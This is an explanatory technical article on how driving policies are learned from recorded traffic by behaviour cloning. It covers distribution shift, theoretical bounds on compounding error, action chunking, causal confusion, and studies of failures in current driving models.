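# Safety of driving policies learned from recorded traffic when conditions change

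## How a driving policy is learned from recorded traffic

A driving policy is the part of an automated driving system that decides how the car moves based on what it senses. It outputs either steering, braking and acceleration commands or a short planned path that simpler software follows. Engineers once wrote most of the policy by hand, as rules about gaps, speeds and right of way. Many developers now have a neural network learn some or all of it from driving logs, which are recordings of real cars in real traffic. The network can learn to steer around a delivery van that blocks half a lane without a hand-written rule, as long as enough recorded drivers have done so. But the logs cover only some roads, weather and manoeuvres, and a car in service will meet others.

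The idea dates from 1989, when Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a small neural network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a coarse camera image and a laser range scan, passed them through 29 hidden units, and chose among 45 turning directions. The first version learned from 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, because collecting enough real ones looked too laborious, and it followed a 400-metre path through campus woodland at half a metre per second. Pomerleau's *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1990) reported a version that learned to drive in under five minutes by watching a person drive.

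### What a driving log holds

NVIDIA, the chip maker, publishes a large collection of logs. NVIDIA's *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore* gives its size as 306,152 clips, or 1,700 hours, from 25 countries, which works out at 20 seconds a clip. In a subset of about 1,100 clips, each one contains:

- video from seven cameras and scans from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light;
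- calibration data that fix where each sensor sits and how it distorts the scene;
- the car's own position and orientation over time;
- three-dimensional boxes around the objects nearby.

Software estimated the car's motion and the boxes after the drive, so both contain some error. Because the list doesn't include pedal or steering-wheel positions, a developer has to infer the driver's actions from how the car moved. There is also no record of why the driver took those actions.

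Companies train on far more than this. According to *ReactBench-AD* (2026), a test of how driving models react to hazards, NVIDIA used 80,000 hours of driving for its Alpamayo 1.5 model and roughly 115,000 for Alpamayo 2. The recorded driver can also be software. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, used to rely heavily on manual driving, but its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports far more driverless miles than manual ones. Software flags poor driving in the driverless recordings, and Waymo generates better alternatives to train on.

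### From recording to training examples

*Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an earlier model in the same family, describes the route from clip to steering in enough detail to follow it. (The current release, according to NVIDIA's *Autonomous Vehicle Model Development*, is Alpamayo 2 Super.)

Each training example is built around one moment in a 20-second clip. The input is the video and the car's own motion from the two seconds before that moment, and the correct answer is the path the car took over the next six seconds. Choosing a different moment gives another example, so at ten moments a second, a single clip would yield about 120 heavily overlapping examples.

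NVIDIA's team first trained the network on raw positions and found that sensor noise interfered with learning. They therefore compute, for each tenth of a second, the acceleration and curvature (how sharply the path bends) that would reproduce the recorded path, while smoothing out the jitter. The answer for each example is then 64 pairs of numbers.

Training a network to reproduce such answers is behaviour cloning. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, writes the objective in a form that covers nearly every version of it:

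$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim p_E}\big[\ell(a, f(s,\theta))\big] \;\approx\; \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \ell(a_j, f(s_j,\theta))$$

- $s$ is a situation, here two seconds of video and motion.
- $a$ is the action that the recorded driver (the "expert") took in it, here the 64 pairs.
- $p_E$ is the probability distribution of situations and actions that the expert's driving produces.
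- $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights, and $f(s,\theta)$ for its output in situation $s$.
- $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the output departs from the recorded action.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over $p_E$. Nobody can compute that average exactly, so training replaces it with the average over the $M$ examples in the log.
- $\arg\min$ picks the weights that make the average loss smallest, and $\theta^*$ is the name for those weights.

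In practice, a computer takes a small random batch of examples, works out how to change the weights to lower the loss on that batch, adjusts them slightly in that direction, and repeats.

The choice of loss matters when recorded drivers respond differently to the same situation. Suppose half of them pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right. If $\ell$ is the squared distance between output and recorded action, the single output with the lowest average loss is the mean of the two actions, which steers the car straight into the obstacle. The usual alternative is to have the network output probabilities and to set $\ell$ to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the recorded action. The network can then put half its probability on each side and none in the middle. Alpamayo-R1 does this by dividing acceleration and curvature into bins, so that each path becomes a string of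 128 symbols, and training the network to predict those symbols much as a language model predicts words. The car still has to take one side, which ALVINN often failed to do, since its output could swing back and forth between the two branches at a fork in the road.

Two features of the formula cause many of the later problems. First, it treats the log as a set of separate examples, so it doesn't represent how one action leads to the next situation. Second, it assumes the recorded driver was right and measures how closely the policy matches that driver, not how much harm an error could do. A 30-centimetre error gets the same penalty beside an empty verge as beside a cyclist. Developers partly address the second problem. NVIDIA's human annotators, for instance, remove clips that show illegal or unsafe driving, and a later training stage rewards the model for better paths.

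### From network output to motion

On the road, Alpamayo-R1 uses a second, smaller network instead of the 128 symbols, which is faster. This network starts from random numbers and refines them in a few steps into a smooth series of accelerations and curvatures. Simple equations of motion then turn that series into a path. For example, at 10 metres per second, a curvature of 0.02 per metre (a bend with a 50-metre radius) turns the car by about one degree in each tenth of a second. Adding up 64 of these intervals gives the car's positions and headings for about the next six seconds.

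Conventionally engineered low-level controllers smooth this path and operate the steering, brakes and motor to follow it. By the time the car has covered the first metre or two, the policy is planning again from new images. *Alpamayo-R1* reports that one pass from input to plan takes 99 milliseconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 1.4 metres.

Small errors in these outputs can lead to large errors in the car's position. If the car followed that 10-metres-per-second plan to the end, a curvature error of 0.001 per metre (the curvature of a circle one kilometre in radius) would shift its final position sideways by about two metres.

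Other models use other formats. AutoVLA, one of the models that *ReactBench-AD* covers, outputs its path as ten symbols from a vocabulary of 2,048, while DriveWAM generates its actions together with video of what it predicts will happen. AutoVLA produced the wrong number of symbols, and so no usable path, in at most 0.15% of the samples in any one test condition. That rate is negligible in a benchmark, but a car that plans ten times a second would need a fallback.

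### End-to-end policies and mixed systems

Older systems split the work into modules. One finds objects, another predicts where they will go, a third plans a path, and engineers design what passes between them. An end-to-end policy replaces these modules with networks that are trained jointly to turn sensor data into the car's motion. Many designs fall between the two, and public debate about them tends to confuse whether the parts were trained together with whether anything checks the output before the car acts on it.

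Waymo's 2025 post describes a model with two encoders. One fuses camera, lidar and radar data, and the other, a vision-language model, interprets unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle. Both feed a decoder that predicts other road users' behaviour and generates the car's path. Training signals flow through the whole model, but it also produces explicit representations of objects and road layouts, which other software can inspect. Waymo uses large versions of the model to train the smaller ones that run in the car. A separate onboard layer then checks every proposed path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes this layer as an independent, hard backstop that applies physical limits and traffic law.

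Outsiders cannot tell how independent the validation layer is. The 2026 post calls the layer "AI-based", and in the 2025 description the decoder that generates the path also generates signals for validating it. If the decoder misses a pedestrian, the validation layer might miss them too. Neither post gives a figure for how often the layer rejects a path.

Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's head of onboard software, said in *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (Axios, 2026) that purely end-to-end systems did not meet the company's safety requirements at its scale. Few companies have as much operating experience as Waymo, but its post includes no data from that comparison, and Axios pointed out that the standard Waymo recommends favours the company with the longest head start. Axios named Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as builders of end-to-end systems.

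Tesla's own account is less clear. Its undated page *AI & Robotics* lists 48 networks and, separately, algorithms that build a representation of the world and plan paths in it. But Ashok Elluswamy, who leads the company's driving software, has described a single network in which, as Teslarati quoted him, "gradients flow all the way from controls to sensor inputs". (Gradients are the signals used to adjust each weight during training.) The page may describe an older design, or the 48 networks may now be trained as one, but the page does not specify which. It also does not mention any separate check on the network's plan before the car carries it out.

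Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* points out that Waymo's commercial fleet also runs a model trained end to end. According to published descriptions, both companies train their models this way. The clearer differences are that Waymo uses lidar and radar, produces intermediate outputs that can be inspected, and has a validation layer. Nobody outside these companies can say how much of either policy comes from copying recorded drivers and how much from later training on rewards.

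### Open loop, closed loop and log replay

In an open-loop test, the policy receives a recorded moment and proposes a plan, and the tester compares the plan with what the recorded driver did. The plan never moves the car, so even if the policy would have drifted towards the kerb, the next recorded frame still shows the car in the middle of its lane, where the human driver kept it.

In a closed-loop test, the policy's actions move the car, whether on a track, on the road or in a simulator, and so determine what its sensors pick up next. If the car drifts towards the kerb, its sensors then view the road from nearer the kerb.

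Log replay is a simple kind of simulation in which the other road users repeat their recorded movements whatever the tested car does. Suppose the policy brakes a second earlier than the recorded driver did. The car behind would have slowed in real traffic, but in replay it follows its recorded path and hits the tested car. Replay can therefore produce collisions that would not have happened, and it cannot show how a real driver would have reacted. Waymo calls replay "open-loop simulation" because the traffic does not respond to the tested car. The label can mislead, since the policy may still be steering its own car through that traffic.

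The same distinction applies to training. Behaviour cloning is open-loop training because the learner takes no actions and only observes the expert (*Rethinking Closed-loop Training for Autonomous Driving*, 2023). *Beyond Behavior Cloning in Autonomous Driving*, a survey from NVIDIA by Chitta, Packer and colleagues, calls cloning the dominant approach and says its basic flaw is that the policy learns from unconnected samples but must then work in a loop where each action affects the next observation.

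The operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a developer declares that the system is meant to work, such as mapped city streets at up to 60 km/h, day or night, with no snow or flooding. These conditions may not match those in the recorded traffic. For example, a system whose declared domain includes heavy rain may have learned from very little driving in it.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

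Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in the training data and those the car meets in use. The situations a car meets depend on who is driving and what the world is like, and either can change.

Policy-induced shift comes from the change of driver. Imagine a straight, dry road where the recorded drivers all kept within 20 centimetres of the lane centre. The policy steers very slightly wrong, and soon the car is 80 centimetres off centre, pointing at the kerb. The road is the same one as in the log, but no recorded driver was ever in that position, so the log has no example of how to get out of it. The next action is likely to be worse, and errors can compound from there. (Santana and Chitta and colleagues call this covariate shift, a term that elsewhere in machine learning covers any change in the inputs.)

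External shift is a change in driving conditions that the policy did not cause. For example, the first snow of the winter hides the lane markings, and the log came from places without snow. The policy faces this shift before it has made any mistake. Imagining the recorded driver back behind the wheel helps distinguish external shift from shift caused by the policy's own errors. That driver would not have drifted into the strange position near the kerb, but would still face the snow.

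Drift and snow therefore need different remedies. To correct drift, the policy needs examples of recovery from the positions it actually gets into. A developer can collect these by letting the policy drive and having an expert supply the right action at each point. Thousands more hours of tidy driving may make the first error rarer, but they contain few recoveries. Practice at recovering on dry roads does little to prepare the policy for snow. For that, the developer needs data from snow, real or generated by a learned model of the world, or a system that recognises snow and stops driving in it.

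Pomerleau wrote in 1989 that training examples must be varied enough to cover the conditions ahead and must also show how to return to the road centre after a mistake. Unfamiliar conditions and steering mistakes often occur together on real roads. Snow, for example, makes the steering less accurate, which carries the car off its line. A developer can cover the new conditions by adding recordings of careful drivers in snow, but the log will still have no example of a car that is already sliding towards the verge.

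## How small errors compound once the policy drives

A policy that has let the car drift towards the kerb may steer it back or make the error worse. Depending on their assumptions, theorists find that the total error over a drive can grow with the square of the drive's length, grow exponentially with it, or not depend on it at all. No real car fully satisfies any of these sets of assumptions, so applying these results to real driving requires care.

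### When the car never recovers

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved that a learned policy's expected number of wrong decisions can grow with the square of the drive's length. They considered a drive of $T$ decisions and a policy that picks the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$ in the situations the recorded driver met. In the worst case, the first error carries the car out of those situations, and the policy gets every later decision wrong.

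Step $t$ then goes wrong if the first error came at or before it. The probability of that is $1-(1-\epsilon)^t$, which is close to $\epsilon t$ while $\epsilon t$ is small. Adding up the steps gives the expected number in error:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\big]\;\approx\;\epsilon\,(1+2+\dots+T)\;\approx\;\frac{\epsilon T^2}{2}$$

One factor of $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first error, and the other from the number of steps that the error then affects. Xu, Li and Yu (2019), in *On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning*, found the same quadratic growth for tasks with no fixed end. They give each step $\gamma$ times the weight of the step before it, with $\gamma$ just below 1. This makes the effective length $1/(1-\gamma)$, and their bound grows with $1/(1-\gamma)^2$.

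A policy that plans ten times a second makes 600 decisions in a minute. If it gets one in 10,000 wrong ($\epsilon = 0.0001$), the formula gives 0.0001 × 600² / 2 = 18 steps in error. If the car recovered immediately from every error, the expected number would be 600 × 0.0001 = 0.06, which is 1/300 of that total.

The errors behind the average of 18 are spread unevenly across the minutes. About 94 in every 100 minutes contain no error, and in the other six the policy drives wrongly for half a minute on average. An open-loop test on recorded moments would score both this policy and the one that recovers at once at 99.99%.

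Ross and Bagnell's theorem allows twice as much error as the sum above:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+T^2\epsilon$$

Here $J$ is the expected total cost of a drive, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi^*$ is the recorded driver. The extra factor of two arises because $\epsilon$ is an average over the drive, so all the errors might fall on the first step, with probability $T\epsilon$, and each would then spoil all $T$ steps. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) point out in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that the bound is tight, meaning that a cloned policy does this badly on some tasks.

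Ross and colleagues also work out how much recovery helps. Let $u$ be the most extra cost that one wrong action can cause if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The extra cost of the whole drive is then at most $uT\epsilon$, which grows only in proportion to the drive's length. If the expert needs two seconds, or 20 steps, to bring the car back into line, $u$ is about 20, and the upper limit on the extra cost of a minute's driving falls from 18 steps to 1.2.

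In this second bound, however, $\epsilon$ is the error rate in the situations the policy itself reaches, which a log of somebody else's driving doesn't show. Their training method, DAgger, is designed to make this rate small. Also, $u$ is not small for every error, because an expert who takes over just after the car has pulled out in front of a lorry may be unable to do anything useful.

The assumption that a policy cannot recover from an error is far too pessimistic for most small errors. A car that runs slightly wide on a straight road still has the lane markings in view, and any decent policy will have learned something about steering towards the middle.

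### When the length of the drive stops mattering

In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) proved that the quadratic bound had been interpreted too pessimistically. For more than a decade, the usual interpretation had been that cloning from a log is inherently bad at long tasks. Their result concerns log loss, the probability-based loss that Alpamayo-R1 uses for its binned actions.

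The proof counts drives instead of steps. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the policy and the expert choose different actions at least once during a drive. Until their actions first differ, both pass through the same situations, so $\rho$ is the same whether the expert drives and the policy's choices are only recorded, or the other way round. A bound on $\rho$ from the expert's recorded drives therefore also holds when the policy drives. The policy does as well as the expert on drives where they never differ, and on the rest it loses at most $R$, the largest total reward a drive can earn, so the expected loss is at most $R\rho$.

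Minimising the log loss over whole recorded drives means finding the policy under which those drives were most probable, and standard statistical theory limits how far such a policy can be from the expert's. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, Foster and colleagues obtain

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ now stands for expected reward, $\hat\pi$ is the trained policy, $n$ is the number of recorded drives, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that training could have chosen from, and $\delta$ is the probability that the guarantee fails. The number of steps appears nowhere. If a drive counts only as crash or no crash, $R$ is 1 and length makes no difference. If every step carries its own cost, $R$ grows with $T$, so the bound grows in proportion to length instead of with its square.

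This is consistent with the older theorem, which takes the error rate per step as given. With independent errors at a rate of 0.0001 per step, the chance of at least one disagreement with the expert is 6% in a minute and 45% in ten minutes. Foster and colleagues show that, for drives of any length, training on enough whole drives of that length keeps the chance of any disagreement during a drive small. When they trained policies on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap to the expert did not widen as the tasks got longer.

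How well does a driving log fit their assumptions?

- **The expert's policy is among those that training can choose.** This fails for human drivers, who act on things the sensors don't record, such as a remembered pothole or an instruction from a passenger. Foster and colleagues have versions of the result for an imperfect match but leave a thorough study of it to others.
- **The same weights serve at every step.** This holds, since a driving network doesn't switch weights from one moment to the next.
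- **The expert is consistent.** Drivers are not, as the example of passing an obstacle on the left or the right showed. With an inconsistent expert, halving the loss can take four times as many recordings instead of twice as many. If every step carries a cost, the number of recordings needed can also grow with the square of the length again.
- **The log contains whole drives.** Many logs consist of short clips. Training on 20-second clips supports a guarantee for 20 seconds of driving that begin the way the clips begin. The next 20 seconds begin wherever the policy has taken the car.

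If a network has a billion weights of 16 bits each, $\log|\Pi|$ is about 11 billion, and the formula gives no guarantee until the recorded data contains tens of billions of drives. Networks usually learn from far less data than such counts suggest, so the absence of $T$ from the formula is more interesting than the number it yields.

### Why steering is harder than choosing between options

The argument of Foster and colleagues relies on the policy matching the expert exactly most of the time. A policy can do this when it chooses between turning left and turning right, but not when it outputs a curvature. If the driver chose 0.0200 per metre and the policy chose 0.0201, that counts as a difference, and on a continuous scale the two will differ at practically every step. $\rho$ is then 1, so the bound provides no guarantee.

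Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) give a simple example in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*. A learner given $n$ exact samples of a well-behaved curve can get within about $1/n$ of the curve everywhere, yet have no chance of hitting its exact value. Dividing the scale into bins restores exact matches, but the rounding introduces a small error that can grow.

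What matters then is what happens to a deviation between one step and the next. Suppose the policy's imperfect steering adds 1 cm of sideways error at every step, always in the same direction, while the existing deviation is multiplied by a factor $g$. After $T$ steps, the car is off its line by

$$d_T=\frac{g^T-1}{g-1}\ \text{cm}$$

If the policy adds 1 cm of error per step and deviations grow by 5% a step ($g = 1.05$), the car is about 3.5 metres off, roughly the width of a lane, after 60 steps (six seconds at ten steps a second). If deviations shrink by 5% a step ($g = 0.95$), it is 19 cm off and never gets beyond 20 cm. If they neither grow nor shrink, it is 60 cm off. The policy adds the same error per step in all three cases, so measuring that error on recorded data cannot distinguish them.

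It would be natural to expect growth only in systems that are hard to control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove otherwise. They consider systems in which any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody is steering and when the expert is. The expert is consistent and reacts smoothly. Even so, there are tasks of this kind on which every policy that is smooth, has no memory and uses no randomness that varies with the situation must have a driving error of at least a constant times

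$$\min\{1.05^{T}\epsilon_n,\;1/(ML^2)\}$$

Here $\epsilon_n$ is the error possible in the expert's own situations after training on $n$ recordings, and $L$ and $M$ limit how abruptly the policy's output can change. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 19 after 60 steps. After 600 steps it is in the trillions, so the cap on the right applies instead.

A one-dimensional simplification shows where the growth comes from. Let the deviation $x$ follow

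$$x_{t+1}=\pm g\,x_t+a_t$$

where $g$ is slightly above 1, $a_t$ is the policy's action, and the learner doesn't know whether the sign is plus or minus. The expert knows the sign and cancels any deviation immediately, so the log contains no deviations from which to infer it. Close to zero, a smooth policy behaves like $a_t = kx_t$ for some fixed number $k$. The deviation is then multiplied by $k+g$ in one case and by $k-g$ in the other, and whatever $k$ is, one of these has a size of at least $g$. The policy has to be wrong in one of the two possible worlds. (The full proof uses a system with more dimensions that would settle down if the policy did nothing, but doing nothing would contradict the recorded actions.)

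The problem is due entirely to missing information, so changing the loss function doesn't help, and the theorem covers offline reinforcement learning as well as cloning. Simchowitz and colleagues prove a harsher result for systems that are unstable without control. If a method learns only from the expert's recordings, its error can double at every step, up to a cap, even if its policy has memory and randomizes its actions.

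In the simulated version of the stable task, the error on held-out expert data fell during training, while the error when the policy was in control rose. Purely random actions beat every learned policy, though more because the task is contrived than because random steering works well. The result still shows that driving can get worse as the loss falls.

The same work contains a more hopeful theorem. Plain cloning's error grows roughly in proportion to $T$ if the recorded situations spread out smoothly around the expert's usual path and the expert steers back from disturbances. In that case, the log contains the corrections that the one-dimensional example lacks.

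### Acting in chunks, or on old observations

Robotics researchers had already found a remedy called action chunking, in which the policy predicts several actions at once and carries them all out before observing again. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains why it can work. In the stable systems above, deviations would die away by themselves, but they grow because the policy reacts to them badly. Chunking makes the policy react less often because it observes less often.

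Suppose, for example, that deviations shrink by 5% a step when left alone, and that the policy's reaction can at worst triple a deviation. A policy that reacts at every step could make the deviation grow exponentially. If it reacts only once every 22 steps, the deviation shrinks to about a third of its size before the next reaction, so even tripling it leaves it slightly smaller than before. Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, with long enough chunks of actions between reactions, the total error in use is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, however long the task.

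The policy must carry out the chunk for this to work. Alpamayo-R1 and many other driving policies predict a long sequence but replan after the first action, so they don't get this protection.

The proof also assumes the system is stable without feedback. On a simulated running robot that lacks this property, chunking made performance much worse. For such systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend randomly disturbing the expert's commands during some recordings and storing the action the expert intended. The log then includes recoveries from small disturbances, and the bound on the error grows only in proportion to the length of the run.

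Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, question whether chunking itself causes the improvement. They compare chunking with a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but uses sensor data from $k$ steps earlier. Older observations contain less of the policy's accumulated error, so they look more like the training data.

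The theory assumes that two runs given the same actions never move further apart. A policy that reacts to the current state can still double a deviation at each step, because the old deviation carries over and a bad reaction adds another of the same size. A chunk of $k$ actions repeats one bad reaction $k$ times, so the deviation grows by a factor of at most $k+1$ per chunk, or $(k+1)^{T/k}$ over a task of $T$ steps. For 60 steps and chunks of ten, the worst case is growth by a factor of 1.8 million, compared with about $10^{18}$ if the deviation doubles at every step. The delayed policy has the same bound as the chunked one.

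Lazzati and colleagues tested this on simulated robot arms. The table gives success rates for the ninety tasks in the Libero-90 benchmark and two tasks from another benchmark, Robomimic.

| Policy | Libero-90 | Robomimic Square | Robomimic Tool Hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action, current observation | 68.9% | 69.0% | 28.0% |
| Action chunks | 89.2% | 85.4% | 75.2% |
| One action, delayed observation | 94.0% | 80.8% | 51.6% |
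| One action, randomly varying delay | 93.6% | 82.4% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay improves performance at least as much as chunking on Libero-90, but provides only about half of chunking's benefit on Tool Hang. Varying the delay at random closes most of that gap. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunked policy also works like an ensemble, because it learns to predict each action from observations of many ages. Compounding error is therefore only part of why chunking helps. Another reason is that human demonstrators pause before they change direction, and an older observation makes the end of a pause easier to predict.

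None of these experiments involved a car, and both remedies have a drawback on the road. At ten decisions a second, a ten-step chunk or delay can leave the policy acting on information up to a second old, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 14 metres. A robot arm can usually tolerate this because the drawer it is opening stays still, but a driving policy would need another system to detect hazards such as cyclists.

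### What a car on a road is like

A car does not return to its lane by itself. At 10 metres per second, a car whose heading is one degree off but whose steering is otherwise perfect drifts sideways by 17 cm every second, or about a metre in six seconds. Although this drift is steady and far slower than exponential growth, it violates the stability condition of Zhang and colleagues and the milder one of Lazzati and colleagues.

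Zhang and colleagues note that robot arms often meet the condition because low-level controllers pull the arm towards the position the policy outputs. Cars have such controllers too, and they can hold a car to a path that is fixed relative to the road. But if each new path starts from the car's current position, a car that has drifted gets a path that starts in the wrong place, and the controllers follow it. Only the policy can then bring the car back to the middle of the lane.

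The unknown sign in the example of Simchowitz and colleagues has no counterpart in ordinary steering, because engineers know how a car responds to its steering wheel, at least on a dry road. Simchowitz and colleagues acknowledge that a learner who knew the system's dynamics could rule out the policies that make it unstable. The theorem fits other people's reactions better. When a car edges forward at a junction, a driver on the main road may slow down to let it in or speed up to close the gap. If the recorded drivers always waited, the log contains little evidence of which will happen, and a policy that edges forward by mistake has no good basis for choosing its next move.

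Lane keeping is easier, because drivers constantly wander a little and correct themselves. A large log therefore contains the examples a cloned policy needs to learn to correct small deviations, but not large ones. Suppose the recorded drivers stayed within 20 cm of the lane centre, and the policy learned from them to reduce its deviation by 5% each step. If each step also adds 1 cm of new error, the car settles just under 20 cm from the centre, where the policy can still correct itself. With 2 cm of new error per step, the car would drift towards 40 cm, and well before reaching it would be in positions where the log has no examples of steering back. Light snow could double the error per step in this way.

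## Misleading cues and missing events in the recordings

A policy can also fail on a dry road, in the middle of its lane, before any error has built up, because of problems in the recordings it learned from. Recorded traffic contains many cues that accompany the right action without causing it, and a network trained to copy drivers may learn to act on them. The recordings also contain very few crashes, near misses and recoveries, so the network can learn little about the situations that matter most for safety.

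### Cues that accompany braking without causing it

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a thought experiment in which a network learns the wrong cue, a mistake known as causal confusion. Two identical networks learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives images of the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other receives the same images with the dashboard masked. Both match the recorded drivers closely. On the road, the network with the masked dashboard brakes for pedestrians, while the other brakes only when the light is already on.

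Training would favour the brake indicator light because it predicts the recorded driver's braking almost perfectly. Suppose the driver brakes once a minute, for three seconds, and the policy makes ten decisions a second. Over the 600 decisions in that minute, the rule "brake if the light was on a moment ago" is wrong only when braking starts and when it ends, so it is right 99.7% of the time. It does just as well on held-out recordings, because the driver's braking also controls the light there. Once the policy drives, the light comes on only if the policy brakes. Since the light is off at the start of the drive, a policy that follows this rule never brakes.

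This is policy-induced shift, even though the car may be exactly where a recorded driver would have been. External shift can also make a cue unreliable. If drivers in one city always slowed beside a certain kind of building because a junction lay behind it, a policy could learn to slow for the building, and then fail to slow at junctions in a city without such buildings.

De Haan and colleagues tested the idea on simple control tasks and video games. When they printed the player's previous action on the Pong screen, the cloned policy predicted held-out actions better but played worse. They also cite an earlier experiment that compared driving policies in Grand Theft Auto V with and without the car's past path as an input. The policy with the past path predicted held-out actions better, but needed more than twice as many interventions (2.9 against 1.3) and had almost twice as many collisions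 (6.5 against 3.4). The collision counts varied a lot between runs, so the size of that gap is uncertain.

A car's past path reveals its previous action almost as clearly as a dashboard light does. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem and treats it as a widespread form of causal confusion.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) disputes this causal account and puts more of the blame on feedback, in which the policy relies on features that predict the action well but that its own actions then change. In the brake-light example, the pedestrian is visible in the images, so a policy would have to look at the pedestrian to get the remaining two decisions in 600 right. The causal account is stronger when the log lacks the real cause, such as a passenger's instruction. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* accepts that even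 unlimited recordings would not help in that case.

As a remedy, de Haan and colleagues propose training one network that can work from any subset of its inputs, then finding the right subset by letting the network drive or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. Both ways of finding the subset require information that is not in the recorded log.

### Cars that stop and do not restart

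In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) found a similar failure in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. Their network received a camera image, the car's speed and a route instruction. A recorded car waiting at a red light stands still for hundreds of consecutive frames and pulls away in only one. Zero speed therefore predicts zero acceleration almost perfectly, and a policy that learns this link may stop and never restart. Codevilla and colleagues call this the inertia problem.

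More training data made performance worse in the hardest test, an unfamiliar town in unfamiliar weather. On empty streets, a network trained on 10 hours of driving completed 91% of its trips and ran out of time on 4%. With 100 hours, it completed 55% and ran out of time on 42%. The researchers think the extra hours mostly repeat the most common behaviour. In the same town in familiar weather, however, timeouts on empty streets fell from 13% to 8% with 100 hours of data.

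Chance also affected how the networks failed. Two were trained on the same 10 hours of recordings but had different random starting points. One ran into other vehicles more often, and the other tended to stop when there was no threat. The recordings were evidently compatible with both behaviors.

Codevilla and colleagues partly fixed this by training the network to predict the car's speed from the image as well, which pushes it to use visual evidence such as free road ahead. In the hardest test, this raised the success rate from 66% to 90% on empty streets but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. The network that timed out on 42% of its trips already had this fix.

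Another approach is to hide the misleading cue from the policy. ChauffeurNet sometimes trained without the car's past motion. But other inputs may contain the same information. *Aero-VPA* (2026) withheld the last velocity command from a drone policy that had been copying it, and the policy relied on the measured velocity instead. Speed can hardly be hidden from a driving policy as well, because stopping distance depends on it.

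*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) explains, for robot arms, why held-out recordings are especially bad at revealing a policy that never starts moving. In the recordings, the demonstrator always moved eventually, and staying still was correct during the idle seconds before that. Cutting those seconds from the recordings raised the arms' success rate from 5% to 49%, while the scores on held-out data got slightly worse. A driving developer could similarly cut some of the waiting at red lights, but would have to leave enough for the policy to learn to wait.

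### The same fault in current models

Larger models have not removed the problem. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, tested NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 with a stationary obstacle in the car's lane. In simulated scenes, 58% of its planned paths ran into the obstacle. Yet a simple classifier could detect almost perfectly whether an obstacle was present, using only the model's internal representation of the images.

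To find out what the plan depended on, the researchers removed one input at a time on real recordings. Removing the car's recent motion changed the planned forward movement about ten times as much as blanking the cameras. The model's written reasoning affected the plan even less than the cameras did. Turning a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane raised the share of explanations that called for a stop from 10% to 99%, but changed the planned distance by only 0.4 metres.

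The failure persisted in closed-loop tests. In 24 reconstructed traffic scenes where only braking could prevent a collision with a stopped car, the policy slowed down but still hit the car in 13. There were no collisions when the researchers gave the path generator the car's exact position and steered the generated paths away from it, so the model was able to produce the necessary braking.

Recent speed is a better cue than a brake light, because a faster car does travel further in the next six seconds. The fault is that the policy gives speed too much weight compared with the obstacle. Cercola and colleagues note that tests on logs can miss this fault, because human drivers seldom get close to a stationary object in their path while still moving fast. For the same reason, the training data would contain few examples that could correct it.

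*CADET* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) audited another planner, SparseDrive, by deleting one detected object at a time and measuring how far the plan moved. On average, deleting an object that could physically affect the car moved the plan 9.5 times as much as deleting one that could not. In some frames, though, deleting an irrelevant object moved the plan as much as deleting a real hazard. Hiding the irrelevant objects changed the standard open-loop scores by less than 10 cm, so those scores would barely reflect the fault. The audit covered only 81 frames and used a geometric rule to decide which objects were irrelevant, so it can't show how common the fault is.

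Retraining may help with some cues. *CausalVAD* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) adjusts a planner's internal representation of the scene using a set of typical driving contexts, to weaken associations that come from the context. But as Guo and colleagues point out, if a cue accompanied braking in every context in the log, statistics from the log alone cannot distinguish it from a cause. Their audit uses physics to make that distinction.

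Some developers hope that models that reason in words will identify causes better. *CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on which objects affected the car and what would change if the scene were different. The best model answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, and four did worse than random guessing. Scores showed no detectable correlation with the accuracy of the models' planned paths, though with so few models only a strong correlation would have been detectable.

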